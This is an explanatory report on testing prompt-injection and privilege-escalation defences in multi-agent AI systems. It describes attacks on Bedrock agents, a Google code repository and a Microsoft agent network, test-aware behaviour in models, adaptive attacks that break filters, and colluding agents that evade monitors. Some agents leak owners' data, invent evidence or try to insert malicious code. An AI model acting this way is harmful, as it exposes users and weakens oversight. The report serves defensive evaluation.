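A company may learn little about the agents it runs even from a benchmark that includes unequal permissions, every topology and a matched baseline. Testers often want a "representative" test system, but they first have to decide whether it should represent the designs most companies use, the designs in which an escalation would do the most harm, or one operator's own system.

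An invented example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose 90% of deployed systems are customer-service teams, where an attack leads to escalation in 2% of runs. The other 10% are coding teams that can publish software, where the same attack leads to escalation in 20% of runs and each success does 50 times as much damage.

| What the test should represent | Answer it gives |
|---|---|
| Common designs | An average escalation rate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8% |
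| High-consequence designs | Coding teams, which account for 98% of the expected damage |
| The operator's own system | Either 2% or 20%, depending on which kind the operator runs |

Testing common designs produces findings that apply to many people, since a flaw in a widely copied default affects everyone who keeps it. But the 3.8% doesn't describe any actual system, and calculating it requires data on private deployments that few testers have. Testing high-consequence designs makes sense when the budget is small and the aim is to prevent the worst outcomes, but it reveals little about how often escalation happens elsewhere. An operator deciding whether to switch a system on needs a test of that system, with its real permissions and filters. Other companies can't rely on the result, and the operator can't rely on it for long if the system keeps changing.

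### A common design with its safeguards off

*When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes attacks on a common commercial design. The team attacked a sample application for Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service businesses use to build teams of agents. In the application, a supervisor agent worked with three specialist agents that forecast energy consumption, advised on solar panels and managed peak demand. The attacker was an ordinary user of the application's chat window.

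Bedrock teams can work in two modes. In one, every request goes to the supervisor, which splits it up and delegates the parts. In the other, a router sends simple requests straight to a specialist and only complex ones to the supervisor. The testers first had to find out which mode was on, because it determined the path their messages would take. They then had to discover which specialists existed. Although instructed not to reveal them, the supervisor described their functions in general terms, which was enough for the testers to direct a message to each one.

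The attackers could target a chosen specialist only after that. They got agents to describe their own instructions and tools, and got the solar-panel agent to open a fraudulent support ticket asking for a refund and credits. Under the authority-based definition, the ticket is an escalation only if customers are not allowed to file such requests themselves. If staff review each ticket before paying, opening the ticket does not by itself get the attacker any money.

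A test that gives the attacker the system's layout skips the discovery steps and may overstate the danger from outsiders. The attack that Liang and colleagues built, for example, rarely worked without knowledge of the layout. Testers can report how often discovery succeeds and how often the attack succeeds once the attacker knows the layout.

The application's design was typical, but its configuration may not have been. Unit 42 ran it with its default instructions and without Bedrock's optional guardrails, which filter the agents' inputs and outputs. Turning on the guardrail against prompt attacks stopped all the attacks. Which setting is more representative depends on how many businesses use the guardrail, so it is safest to publish results with it on and with it off.

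### Privileged agents in Google's repository

The design of a public Google code repository had much more serious potential consequences. The repository holds the Agent Development Kit (ADK) for Python, a toolkit for building agents. Developers had downloaded it more than 90 million times, according to *«Агент против агента»* (Antipov, 2026), so malicious code in the toolkit could have reached a great many other systems.

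Google was using AI agents to help run a code repository. A triage agent read code changes and bug reports submitted by outsiders, and could label them and post comments. More privileged agents reviewed code and carried out requests, and were meant to start only when a trusted project member posted a comment. In *I'll Just Call You*, Lisichkin (2026) explains how an outsider could bypass this restriction. The software checked which account had posted the comment, and the triage agent posted from a user account with trusted-collaborator status. Text planted in a code change could lead the triage agent to post a comment that started a privileged agent and gave it the outsider's instructions.

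The triage agent was a confused deputy because its account was authorized to start the privileged agent and the outsider was not. Testing the triage agent alone would probably have missed the danger, because posting comments was its job. Lisichkin says in the abstract of a later conference talk that the impact looked "almost boring" at first glance.

Lisichkin, of the security company Pillar Security, demonstrated the attack in his own copy of the set-up, where he could run code on the privileged agent's machine and take its access token. The token allowed him to edit other people's comments and to submit or dismiss reviews, but not to merge changes into the toolkit. An attacker could have used it to forge a record in which a project member asked for a review and the agent approved the code. One of the project's maintainers would still have had to merge the change.

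Soon after the first discovery, Google added two more agents with a similar weakness. One analysed outsiders' bug reports, and the other wrote a fix when a trusted member asked for one. The analysis agent again used the collaborator account, so text planted in a report could get it to start the agent that wrote fixes. This attack could also have exposed the account's long-lived token and a key to a Google Cloud project.

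Lisichkin reported the two problems on 2 and 5 June 2026. Google had removed the newer agents' workflows by 2 July. It confirmed on 9 July that it had hardened the repository and on 21 July that it had fixed the second problem. It paid no reward for the first report because the attack depended on deceiving a maintainer. It judged the second problem's impact lower than reported because code goes through another internal review before entering Google's codebase. Antipov reports that giving the triage agent its own bot account could have prevented most of the attack.

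PointGuard AI's *Google ADK Lets Low-Trust Agents Influence Privileged Automation* reports no confirmed real attack. However, Lisichkin sent Google a log of other people's injection attempts, and another researcher had already got the triage agent to post a test marker.

Pillar Security calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. That description fits the flaw, which existed in a repository in daily use, but the complete attack ran only in the researcher's copy. The case is strong evidence that a dangerous design was in use, but it doesn't show how often attacks on such designs succeed. Based on this case, testers can look for any check meant for trusted people that an agent's output can satisfy.

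### A live network of more than 100 agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a human owner and ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a GPT-5-class model. The agents woke every few minutes, posted on a forum, exchanged private messages and traded goods. By the time of the tests, they had built up reputations and weeks of conversations.

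In one test, researchers sent one agent a message, framed as a game, with instructions to send back its owner's private wallet data and pass the instructions on. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and all six disclosed the data. It kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, using over 100 model calls billed to the owners, until the agents reached their action limits.

This result covers only six of the platform's agents. It also doesn't show how much the interaction between agents contributed, because each agent gave away its own owner's data and the attacker could have messaged all six directly. Sending the request directly to each agent would show whether agents are more likely to comply with one another than with the attacker, or whether the relay only saved the attacker five messages.

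Another test was closer to a confused deputy. The attacker told one agent to help a second agent settle in, to ask about its set-up and to report back. The first agent wrote its own friendly questions, which showed no sign of the attacker's involvement. Over five messages, the second agent disclosed its owner's medical schedule, pharmacy, disability accommodation and emergency contact, and the first agent passed the answers to the attacker.

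In a third test, a false accusation against one agent spread widely but gave the attacker no access to anything. It drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents invented supporting evidence. One agent wrote 108 of the comments.

A few agents limited the spread of the attacks. One began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions contained only a general line about protecting its owner's data. Another wrote a statement of privacy principles that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later echoed its language when refusing attacks that had worked before. This suggests the warnings helped, but testers would need to compare the network with a similar one without them to be sure.

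The change also makes success rates harder to interpret. The researchers' own attacks prompted the discussion that led to the privacy statement, so earlier attacks affected the results of later ones. If an operator had installed a new filter between two rounds of attacks, evaluators might have credited the filter with an effect the forum posts caused.

An agent that resists attacks in one test system may not resist them in another. Microsoft Research found Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly immune to prompt injection in a simulated marketplace, while GPT-5 did poorly in the network tests. The models and attacks also differed, so these results don't prove that the network caused the gap, but a good marketplace score is still a poor reason to skip the network test.

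### Owners, newcomers, memory and human approval

These three systems have features that most benchmarks leave out. In the office example, one company can write a single permissions table for everybody. When agents have different owners, the table must also specify whose data each agent may pass to whom. For example, an agent on the Microsoft platform may be allowed to read its owner's medical details but not to share them with another owner's agent. Collecting evidence is also harder, because no single agent sees the whole path of an attack. Companies whose agents deal with one another would have to pool their logs to reconstruct it.

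Attackers can also add agents of their own. In another of Microsoft's tests, the attacker needed only the standard sign-up to register three agents with official-sounding names. All three contacted the same agent about an invented audit, and each named the other two as people who could confirm it. Many of the targeted agents complied. One summarised its private conversations with five others, and another added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions. Nearly all the benchmarks in Yang and colleagues' audit have fixed membership, so testers can't use them to reproduce this attack.

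Operators also change which agents a deployed system includes. A thorough test of Google's repository before the two newer agents were added would have missed the second problem. Operators should therefore repeat the escalation tests after adding an agent, connecting an account or widening a permission.

When agents keep memory between sessions, resetting them before each run makes the runs independent but erases the relationships, habits and planted text that build up in real use. Attacking the live system keeps that history but lets each attack affect the next. Testers can avoid both problems by saving a copy of the system after weeks of ordinary work and restoring it before every run. A single run can then last for several sessions without influencing the others. Testing copies from different dates would show whether the agents become easier or harder to attack as their memories grow.

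Human approval is the hardest of these features to simulate. An automated test has to assume that the reviewer approves everything or refuses everything, and both assumptions are wrong when the attack aims to deceive the reviewer. Suppose 20 of 100 attacks present a malicious code change to a maintainer who normally accepts 5% of such changes. On average, the maintainer accepts one of the 20. If a forged record of an earlier approval raises the acceptance rate to 50%, the maintainer accepts ten.

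To measure this, a tester can give reviewers a mix of legitimate and malicious changes, attach the forged record to half of each kind, and ask for the usual decisions. The results should also include the share of legitimate changes that reviewers reject. Outside testers may not know which approval steps exist. Lisichkin had only public information about the repository, so operators have good reason to run or commission tests of their own systems.

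Reviewers who know they are in a study will probably be more careful than they are during a busy workday. The agents may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

### Agents that suspect a test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report on the findings by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

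A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and even a model that does believe it may not act differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. It also cites a study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

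Some recent models do seem to behave differently when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used a single task, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to take seriously.

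In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal workings during behavioural audits. In 43% of transcripts, Anthropic linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices became better or worse.

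Escalation rates measured in tests may be too high, even though one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models at OpenAI in safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted its performance substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was right and in the other if it was wrong. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) suggests that tests may also overstate misbehavior because a model may misbehave when it detects that a simulated action has no consequences.

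In the office example, the orchestrator's behavior may depend on what it infers the test is for. It may pass on the applicant's request more readily if it infers that the test measures how well it completes office work, and it may refuse if it infers that the test measures security. Suppose it suspects a security test in 80% of runs, and leaks the records in 1% of those runs and 10% of the others. The measured leak rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%, while a deployed orchestrator that never suspects a test would leak the records 10% of the time.

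The tester can run the same attack with different cues, such as no mention of a test, a stated security purpose and a stated office-work purpose. If the leak rate changes a lot, the tester should report the range instead of a single figure. This is better than discarding the runs in which an agent mentioned a test, which isn't enough to recover the 10%. A clumsy attack may cause both the suspicion and the refusal, so the remaining runs would contain the better attacks. An agent can also suspect a test without writing it down.

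In a multi-agent system, the tester should record suspicion separately for each agent. The agent that reads a CV may notice that it looks artificial but leave that out of its summary. The mail agent, which sees only a short instruction, may have no reason to be suspicious. One agent could also tell the others that they are in a test, so a single unrealistic document could change the behaviour of the whole team.

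Some evaluators have judged their results unusable because the model recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, left GPT-6 Astra out of part of their study for UK AISI because it recognised the simulation too often. They also think Opus 5.5 may have behaved better partly because it suspected it was in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model for a similar reason.

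Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing bad behaviour just because the model thought it was in a simulation. They were investigating an incident from July 2026 in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project during a security test. The model had stated, wrongly, that the people it was targeting were simulated. An agent that makes this mistake in a company's live system could do real damage while believing its actions were harmless.

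A successful escalation in a test is important evidence whether or not the agents suspected a test, because it proves that a route through the permissions exists. A low success rate is weaker evidence, since the agents might have acted more cautiously than they would in real use. Such suspicion affects results for the enforced parts of the system least. The database's access check, for example, returns the same result whether or not the orchestrator suspects a test. Results for the last stage of the path from planted text to effect, when an attempted action is either blocked or carried out, should therefore carry over best to real use, provided that the agents attempt similar actions there.

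More realistic tests can reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) presented test transcripts that the models of the time couldn't reliably tell from real coding work. GPT-6 Astra's reaction to AISI's later simulation suggests that testers will have to keep making their tests more realistic. A restored copy of an operator's own system has an advantage because its documents, names and old conversations come from real use.

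Operators can also check a test's realism without waiting for an attack. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using monitoring in deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. For the office, the company could measure how often the orchestrator acts on harmless instructions in documents, such as a request to reply by Friday, and compare the rate in daily work with the rate in the test. If the rate is much higher in daily work, the measured escalation rate is probably too low.

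## Keeping defences from being tuned to published attacks

Even a realistic test loses value once the developers of a defence have seen its attacks. Suppose the company in the office example puts a filter on everything the reader agent opens, runs 100 published injections against it, and finds that none gets the staff records out. The filter may recognise attempts to misdirect an agent, or it may only recognise those 100 texts. Three claims give a reason to suspect the second:

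1. A published attack set stays the same whatever defence it meets.
2. Developers can tune a defence to that set, on purpose or by accident.
3. Real attackers can change their attacks after seeing how a defence behaves.

If all three are true, a low static ASR, meaning a low ASR against a fixed set, doesn't establish that a defence is robust.

Most current evaluations test defences against attacks that don't adapt to them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* lists using a fixed attack strategy as a common flaw in agent evaluations. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, gives its attacker no feedback and excludes adaptive attackers from its scope. Defences that control an agent's actions from outside the model, such as CaMeL, mostly face the same kind of test. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt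 Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), some developers of these defences have attacked their own designs, but the field has no standard, independent test in which the attacker adapts to the defence.

### What tuning does to a score

The effect of tuning is easiest to see in detectors, because researchers can control which attacks a detector learns from. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes a detector that scored 100% when the researchers split their prompts at random into training and test sets. When they withheld three types of attack from training entirely, accuracy fell to 75.5%. In the random split, 70.1% of the test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt, so the perfect score may partly reflect memorisation.

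Not every detector loses this much. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a test that withheld each of four attack families in turn. The detector still caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from the missing family, with no false alarms. But all four families are attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions, so the missing one may have resembled the other three. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites work in which ordinary splits inflated a measure of detector quality by several points compared with withholding a whole data set. The second claim therefore holds for only some defences, and a reader can't tell which ones from scores on familiar attacks.

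### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested the third claim on 12 published defences, most with a reported ASR near zero. Three add protective wording to the prompt, three train the model against known attacks, four use a separate detector, and two rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

In each attack, the attacker ran a loop of proposing texts, scoring the results and using the scores to write better texts. The researchers ran this loop in four ways: with the model's gradients, reinforcement learning, a search guided by a language model, and human attackers, more than 500 of whom joined an online competition. For each defence they chose the method they thought most likely to work, and checked the successful attacks by hand.

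Most of the defences broke in over 90% of cases. *AgentDojo*'s fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can recognise it, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's task after that text. The search raised the success rates against both above 95%. It raised the rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a detector, did better than most but still let through 71% of attacks.

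One successful attack on prompt sandwiching presented the harmful action as a step that the user's task required, much like the data-theft attacks that got past the same defence in An and colleagues' tests. Nasr and colleagues point out that the trained models failed in the same way as earlier image classifiers trained on a fixed set of manipulated pictures. They note that training gave the classifiers meaningful protection only when it included generating new attacks throughout.

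The 12 rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers followed each defence's original test, and those tests differed. The study also left out defences such as CaMeL, which limit what an agent can do even after an injection has compromised the model. Its results show that adaptive attackers can defeat defences meant to recognise or ignore malicious text, but not that every defence fails.

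### How AutoDojo writes new injections

*AutoDojo* turns this kind of attack into a benchmark that other researchers can run. It keeps the tasks and tools of *AgentDojo* and *AgentDyn* but replaces their fixed injections with ones written for the agent and defence under test.

The imagined attacker can write in one or more places that the agent will read, such as a hotel review, and can learn only whether the attack succeeded. Apart from that feedback, the attacker has only public knowledge about the main types of defence. The attacker doesn't know the user's request, the model or the defence in use.

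For each attacker's goal, the program starts with injections from existing attacks and ranks them by the number of user tasks in which each one works. It then repeats three steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the ranking and works out what kind of defence could explain it.
2. It writes one new injection, by revising a leading text, combining two, or trying a different approach.
3. The program plants the new text, runs the defended agent on the user tasks that read it, and adds the result to the ranking.

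After six rounds, the program returns its best new injection. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini on 389 attack cases from *AgentDojo*'s banking, Slack and travel environments. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Static ASR | AutoDojo ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 58.6 | 52.4 |
| PIGuard | 43.9 | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| DataFilter | 64.9 | 12.6 | 33.4 |
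| ProtectAI | 47.4 | 7.2 | 15.4 |
| DRIFT | 49.1 | 2.6 | 6.4 |
| Progent | 63.2 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| ROPE | 59.6 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| CaMeL | 26.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

PIGuard, DataFilter and ProtectAI filter the text that the agent reads, and all three did much worse against the new injections. PIGuard deletes sentences that look like instructions. In one case, it removed the fixed attack, which addressed the agent directly. The new version put the attacker's account number in what looked like an ordinary bill, with no sentence that read as a command, and PIGuard passed it on to the agent, which paid it.

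The last four defences restrict the agent's actions, and new wording helped the attacker much less against them. ROPE and CaMeL track where the values in a tool call came from, so even if the attacker makes a bill more convincing, its account number still didn't come from the user. CaMeL got a perfect score, but the agent completed only 26.3% of its normal tasks. ROPE kept most of the agent's usefulness, though some of the researchers behind *AutoDojo* also developed ROPE.

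Several AutoDojo rates, including the rate with no defence, are lower than the static ones because the program must return a new text even when an old one worked better. A real attacker would use whichever text works best for each goal, so the danger is at least as great as the higher of the two figures. The researchers ran each evaluation only once, so differences of a few points mean little.

### When the model deserves the credit

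The static attack succeeded against undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 in 0.3% of cases (about one in 389), so any defence tested on that model with that attack would appear nearly perfect, even one that did nothing. With ProtectAI, one of the ten defences, the attack succeeded more often (2.8%) than with no defence.

The tester should first run the attacks on the undefended system. If they fail there too, a result of zero with the defence in place is no evidence that the defence works, as with Safin and colleagues' injected document.

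The 0.3% also doesn't show whether Haiku resists injections in general or only a well-known one. AutoDojo's new injections raised the rate to 1.8%, so the model's resistance extended beyond the familiar wording, at least against this attacker. Static tests also understated the vulnerability of a stronger model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro. With PIGuard in place, the model's ASR rose from 0.0% under the static attack to 8.2% under AutoDojo. PIGuard also reduced the share of normal tasks the model completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

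How precisely the user words a request also matters. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, new injections succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user specified the action and all its details, and in 54.2% when the user left the choice of action to a document, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. The second figure comes from only 24 cases, but most other filters and models showed the same pattern. In the office, "summarise this week's applications" gives an attacker less opportunity than "deal with this week's applications", and a test should include both kinds of request.

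*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with different attacks. It tested seven defences on two small open models, using six methods that revise an injection after seeing how the agent responds. On Qwen3-4B, the highest ASR against each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign had low ASRs with fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks raised them to as high as 50%.

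Part of that gap may come from the choice of cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, while the adaptive ones ran on 40 that the researchers picked from those where the model was vulnerable. But that selection can't fully explain the largest increases. A defence with a static ASR of 2% fails in about eight of 420 cases. Even if all eight were among the 40, its rate there would be 20%, well short of 50%. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would show how much of the gap is due to adaptation.

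He and colleagues blame the narrow range of attacks used in training. Even an automated attacker tends to repeat one successful trick, so thousands of training examples can cover only a few kinds of attack. They trained their own defence against an attacker rewarded for variety, and kept the attack success rate of all six adaptive methods below 10%. The result is encouraging, but they chose the attacks used to test the defence they had designed.

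### Is the attacker realistic?

Adaptive attackers in an evaluation may have access that no real attacker would get. Nasr and colleagues placed no practical limit on computing power, and for some detectors they gave the search the detector's own confidence score. They wanted to find out whether a defence can be broken at all, not how likely an attack is.

Such access matters less than one might expect. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), a method that only queries the agent did better than one that needs the model's weights. In *AutoDojo*, the attack program's ASR fell from 28.0% to 23.4% when it was given PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure. The program optimised its texts mainly to get past the filter, and those texts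 were worse at directing the agent.

Repeated attempts are harder for a real attacker to arrange. AutoDojo writes only six new texts per goal, but it tries each one on every user task that reads the planted passage. With up to 21 tasks in an environment, that could take 126 runs of the agent (6 × 21). A job applicant who sent 126 CVs to one company would attract attention, but they could instead practise on a copy of the office system built from public software and send only the best CV. Whether that works depends on how well attacks carry over from the copy to the real system.

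### Replaying an attack and transferring it

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measures how well attacks carry over. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which one model tries to get another to break a rule, for example by revealing a password or accepting a forged review. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and remembers the earlier ones, while the defender starts afresh each round.

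Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. In the first round, attacks succeeded against the three defenders in 0.0%, 0.0% and 1.0% of contests. After 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%. Extra attempts alone would raise the rate somewhat, so the researchers also ran three scenarios with an attacker that couldn't see its earlier attempts. It won none of 36 contests, while an attacker that could see them won 13 of 36, so the improvement came mostly from learning.

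They then saved the sequences of messages from 62 successful contests and replayed each one three times against every model:

| Target of the replay | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| The model the attack originally beat | 125 of 186 (67.2%) |
| One of the other two models | 44 of 372 (11.8%) |

An applicant who practised on an accurate copy of the office would therefore have a good chance of repeating the attack on the real one, but a much poorer chance if the copy ran a different model. The benchmark has no working tools and only one defending model at a time, so these rates may not apply to a team of agents.

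A saved attack is a good way for testers to check whether a company has fixed a system that the attack once beat, provided they run it several times. It is a poor test of a different model, which may resist the saved attack but fail against a new one. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but attacks that had beaten Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A published set of attacks that beat weaker models may therefore make a stronger model look safer than it is.

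### When an adaptive attack fails

An adaptive attacker writes new texts for every system, so no two defences face the same test, and a difference in their scores may be due to luck in the search. Results from human attackers are even harder to compare, because nobody can rerun a competition with the same people in the same state of knowledge. Yet human attackers were the most effective in the study by Nasr and colleagues, where they broke every defence in a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A tester can make comparisons more reliable by fixing the number of attempts, repeating the search and publishing the transcripts.

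A failed search is even harder to interpret. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) trained the model Gemma to behave the same way whether or not a document contains an injection. This cut its ASR on *AgentDojo*'s fixed attacks from 39.5% to 1.0%, with almost no loss of usefulness. The paper then tried PISmith, a program that learns to write injections from a reward for each success. For most combinations of model and defence, it never earned a reward, so it had nothing to learn from.

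Dhouib and colleagues write that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and they limit their claims to fixed attacks. Their caution is justified, because a search could fail due to a weak attacker rather than a strong defence.

An attack described as adaptive can still be weak. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) tested a defence against malicious tool descriptions using attacks reworded to get around it. The reworded attacks did worse than the originals even when the agent had no defence. Their ASR of zero against the defence is therefore weak evidence that it works, although ASR also stayed very low when two automated searches produced stronger attacks.

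The length of the search also matters. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tried to extract secrets from a single model's hidden instructions, using ten attacks per round. After 25 rounds, no defence that relied on the model had fully failed. When the attacks continued, five such defences failed between rounds 39 and 277 (roughly 390 to 2,770 attempts). Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security checks for AI systems.

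The researchers' best defence, a filter on the model's output, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks across two configurations. But the filter blocks any answer that contains text from the hidden instructions, and the scoring rule counts a leak only if the same text appears. A secret spelled backwards could pass the filter and still be scored as no leak. The researchers claim more for the filter than this result shows, which is only that it worked as programmed.

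Two checks make a failed search for attacks more informative. The tester should first run the same search on the undefended system and on a defence that others have already broken. If the search fails there too, its failure against the new defence is not evidence that the defence works. The tester should also report how the success rate changes as the search continues. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, the success rate was still rising at round 15, so a longer search would probably have found more successful attacks.

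Passing these checks still shows only how well a defence holds up against the attacker tested. *AgentSys* (2026) describes a defence that isolates outside text from the main agent's memory. It reports an ASR of 30.66% without the defence. With it, the ASR was 0.78% against fixed attacks, 1.43% against one the developers adapted by hand and 2.06% against an automated search. This is good evidence that the defence works against attackers of that strength, but an independent team with a larger budget might achieve a higher rate.

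### A defence that stops one attacker but not two

All of these results concern single agents. In a multi-agent system, an attacker can also change which agents take part in the attack, and a defence tuned to one compromised agent may fail against two that cooperate.

In *ORBIT*, Hagag and colleagues provide the means to test this. The framework divides an experiment into six parts: the agents and their links, the task, the attack, the defence, the order in which agents act, and the scoring. A tester can change one part and keep the others the same. The researchers compared four defences:

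- A security prompt warns every agent about attacks.
- A monitor judges each action separately.
- A guardian agent also judges each action, but remembers what came before.
- A dual-model design has a separate model summarise tool results before the main model sees them.

In the coding experiment, several agents worked on problems in the same software project. In one version, a single compromised agent secretly tried to add security flaws, and in the other, two agents did so together. The monitor was GPT-5 Nano, a much weaker model than the GPT-5.4 agent it watched. The last column shows results from a separate test in which a malicious user asked web-browsing agents to do harm. All figures are percentages of attacks that succeeded.

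| Defence | One compromised agent | Two colluding agents | Malicious user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 | 30 | 36 |
| Security prompt | 64 | 40 | 7 |
| Monitor | 12 | 30 | 10 |
| Guardian | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Dual-model design | 48 | 24 | 9 |

The monitor's results against one agent and against two are very unlikely to differ by chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two effects is 40 to 80 percentage points. The evidence that the monitor is useless against collusion is weaker, because each 30% rate has an interval of about 19% to 44%, so the monitor could modestly help or hurt.

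The guardian's memory of earlier actions didn't help against the pair, whose actions can each look harmless on their own. The security prompt was the best defence against a malicious user but had no measurable effect on a compromised agent.

The monitor also wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks. The agents recovered by trying again, so they completed about as many tasks as before. Making the monitor less strict removed the false alarms, but the compromised agent's success rate rose from 12% to 30%.

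ORBIT uses fixed attack templates and acknowledges that this probably makes the defences look stronger than they are. The 30% figure for colluding agents is still credible as a minimum, but the monitor's 12% is less reliable, because a compromised agent that learned what the monitor blocks might get more attacks through.

An experiment on assigning software tasks also shows why testers need to measure the undefended result first. Colluding agents gained no measurable advantage over honest ones even without a defence, so there was no measurable advantage for a defence to remove. A tester who looked only at the defended runs might have credited the defence with preventing collusion.

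### Withholding more than the wording

A better test withholds some attacks from developers until the defence is finished. For a single detector, withholding some types of attack may be enough. In a multi-agent system, a developer can also tune a defence to where the attack enters, which agents can message which others, which agent holds which permission, and what the attacker wants. For example, a filter on CVs may score perfectly because every test attack arrives in a CV.

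The table applies this to the office.

| Part of the test | Developers may see | Final test adds | Basis for withholding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack family | Requests disguised as routine office steps | False claims of earlier approval | Tried with detectors and in multi-agent systems |
| Entry point | CVs | Web pages | Inference from single-agent results |
| Topology | A star around the orchestrator | A chain from the reader to the mail agent | Inference, though several studies compare topologies |
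| Permission layout | Only the mail agent can send email | The orchestrator can send email too | Inference |
| Attacker's goal | Sending staff records to an outsider | Changing an employee's salary | Tried with single agents |

Two studies have tested multi-agent defences on attacks that were new to those defences. *BlindGuard* (2025) reports that its defence did better on most topologies than G-Safeguard did when G-Safeguard was trained on one kind of attack and tested on another. *OpenEvoShield* (2026) introduced eight new attacks over time. The success rate of an existing defence, INFA-GUARD, fell from 92.5% to 51.8%, while the paper's own defence lost about two points with each new attack and recovered within eight rounds. Both studies used question-answering tasks, in which one agent rarely holds authority that another lacks. The results support withholding attack families but don't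 show how large the drop would be for privilege escalation.

Developers of multi-agent defences often report results on several topologies. *SAIGuard* (2026) and *OpenEvoShield* both cover chains, trees, stars and random layouts. Testing on all four is useful, but it doesn't replace withholding one, because a developer who sees every result while adjusting the defence can tune it to all four.

One reason to withhold entry points is that attack success varied widely between environments in AutoDojo's tests of PIGuard. On GPT-4o-mini, new injections succeeded in 56.3% of cases in the banking environment, 15.2% in Slack and 8.6% in travel. These environments also differ in their tasks and the attacker's goals, so the entry point may explain only part of the variation. The reason to withhold permission layouts is that giving one agent a new permission can open a route that no earlier attack could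 have used, as happened when Google added two agents to its code repository. An experiment that changed only the permissions would show how much the layout matters for a given defence.

Jain and colleagues offer a working model for holding out goals. In their competition, teams developed attackers and defenders on ten scenarios, and the organisers then scored these on the 21 others. The organisers have since released all 21, so future developers can tune to them as well, and the next competition will need new scenarios.

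A tester doesn't have to run every combination. Suppose each of the five parts has three versions, two that developers may see and one that the tester withholds. That makes 3^5 = 243 possible tests, which fall into useful groups:

- 2^5 = 32 contain nothing new to the developers.
- 5 × 2^4 = 80 change exactly one part.
- One changes all five.

A sample from the first two groups shows which kind of change the defence can't handle. If the leak rate rises only when the entry point changes, the developers have probably protected the CV rather than the whole system. The test that changes everything comes closest to what a new attacker would do, but a failure there doesn't show which change caused it.

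Withheld attacks may simply be stronger or weaker than the familiar ones, so the tester should run both sets without the defence as well. In this invented example, the raw ASR with the defence is only slightly higher on the new attacks:

| Attacks | ASR without the defence | ASR with the defence | Share of successful attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 40% | 2% | 95% |
| Withheld | 8% | 4% | 50% |

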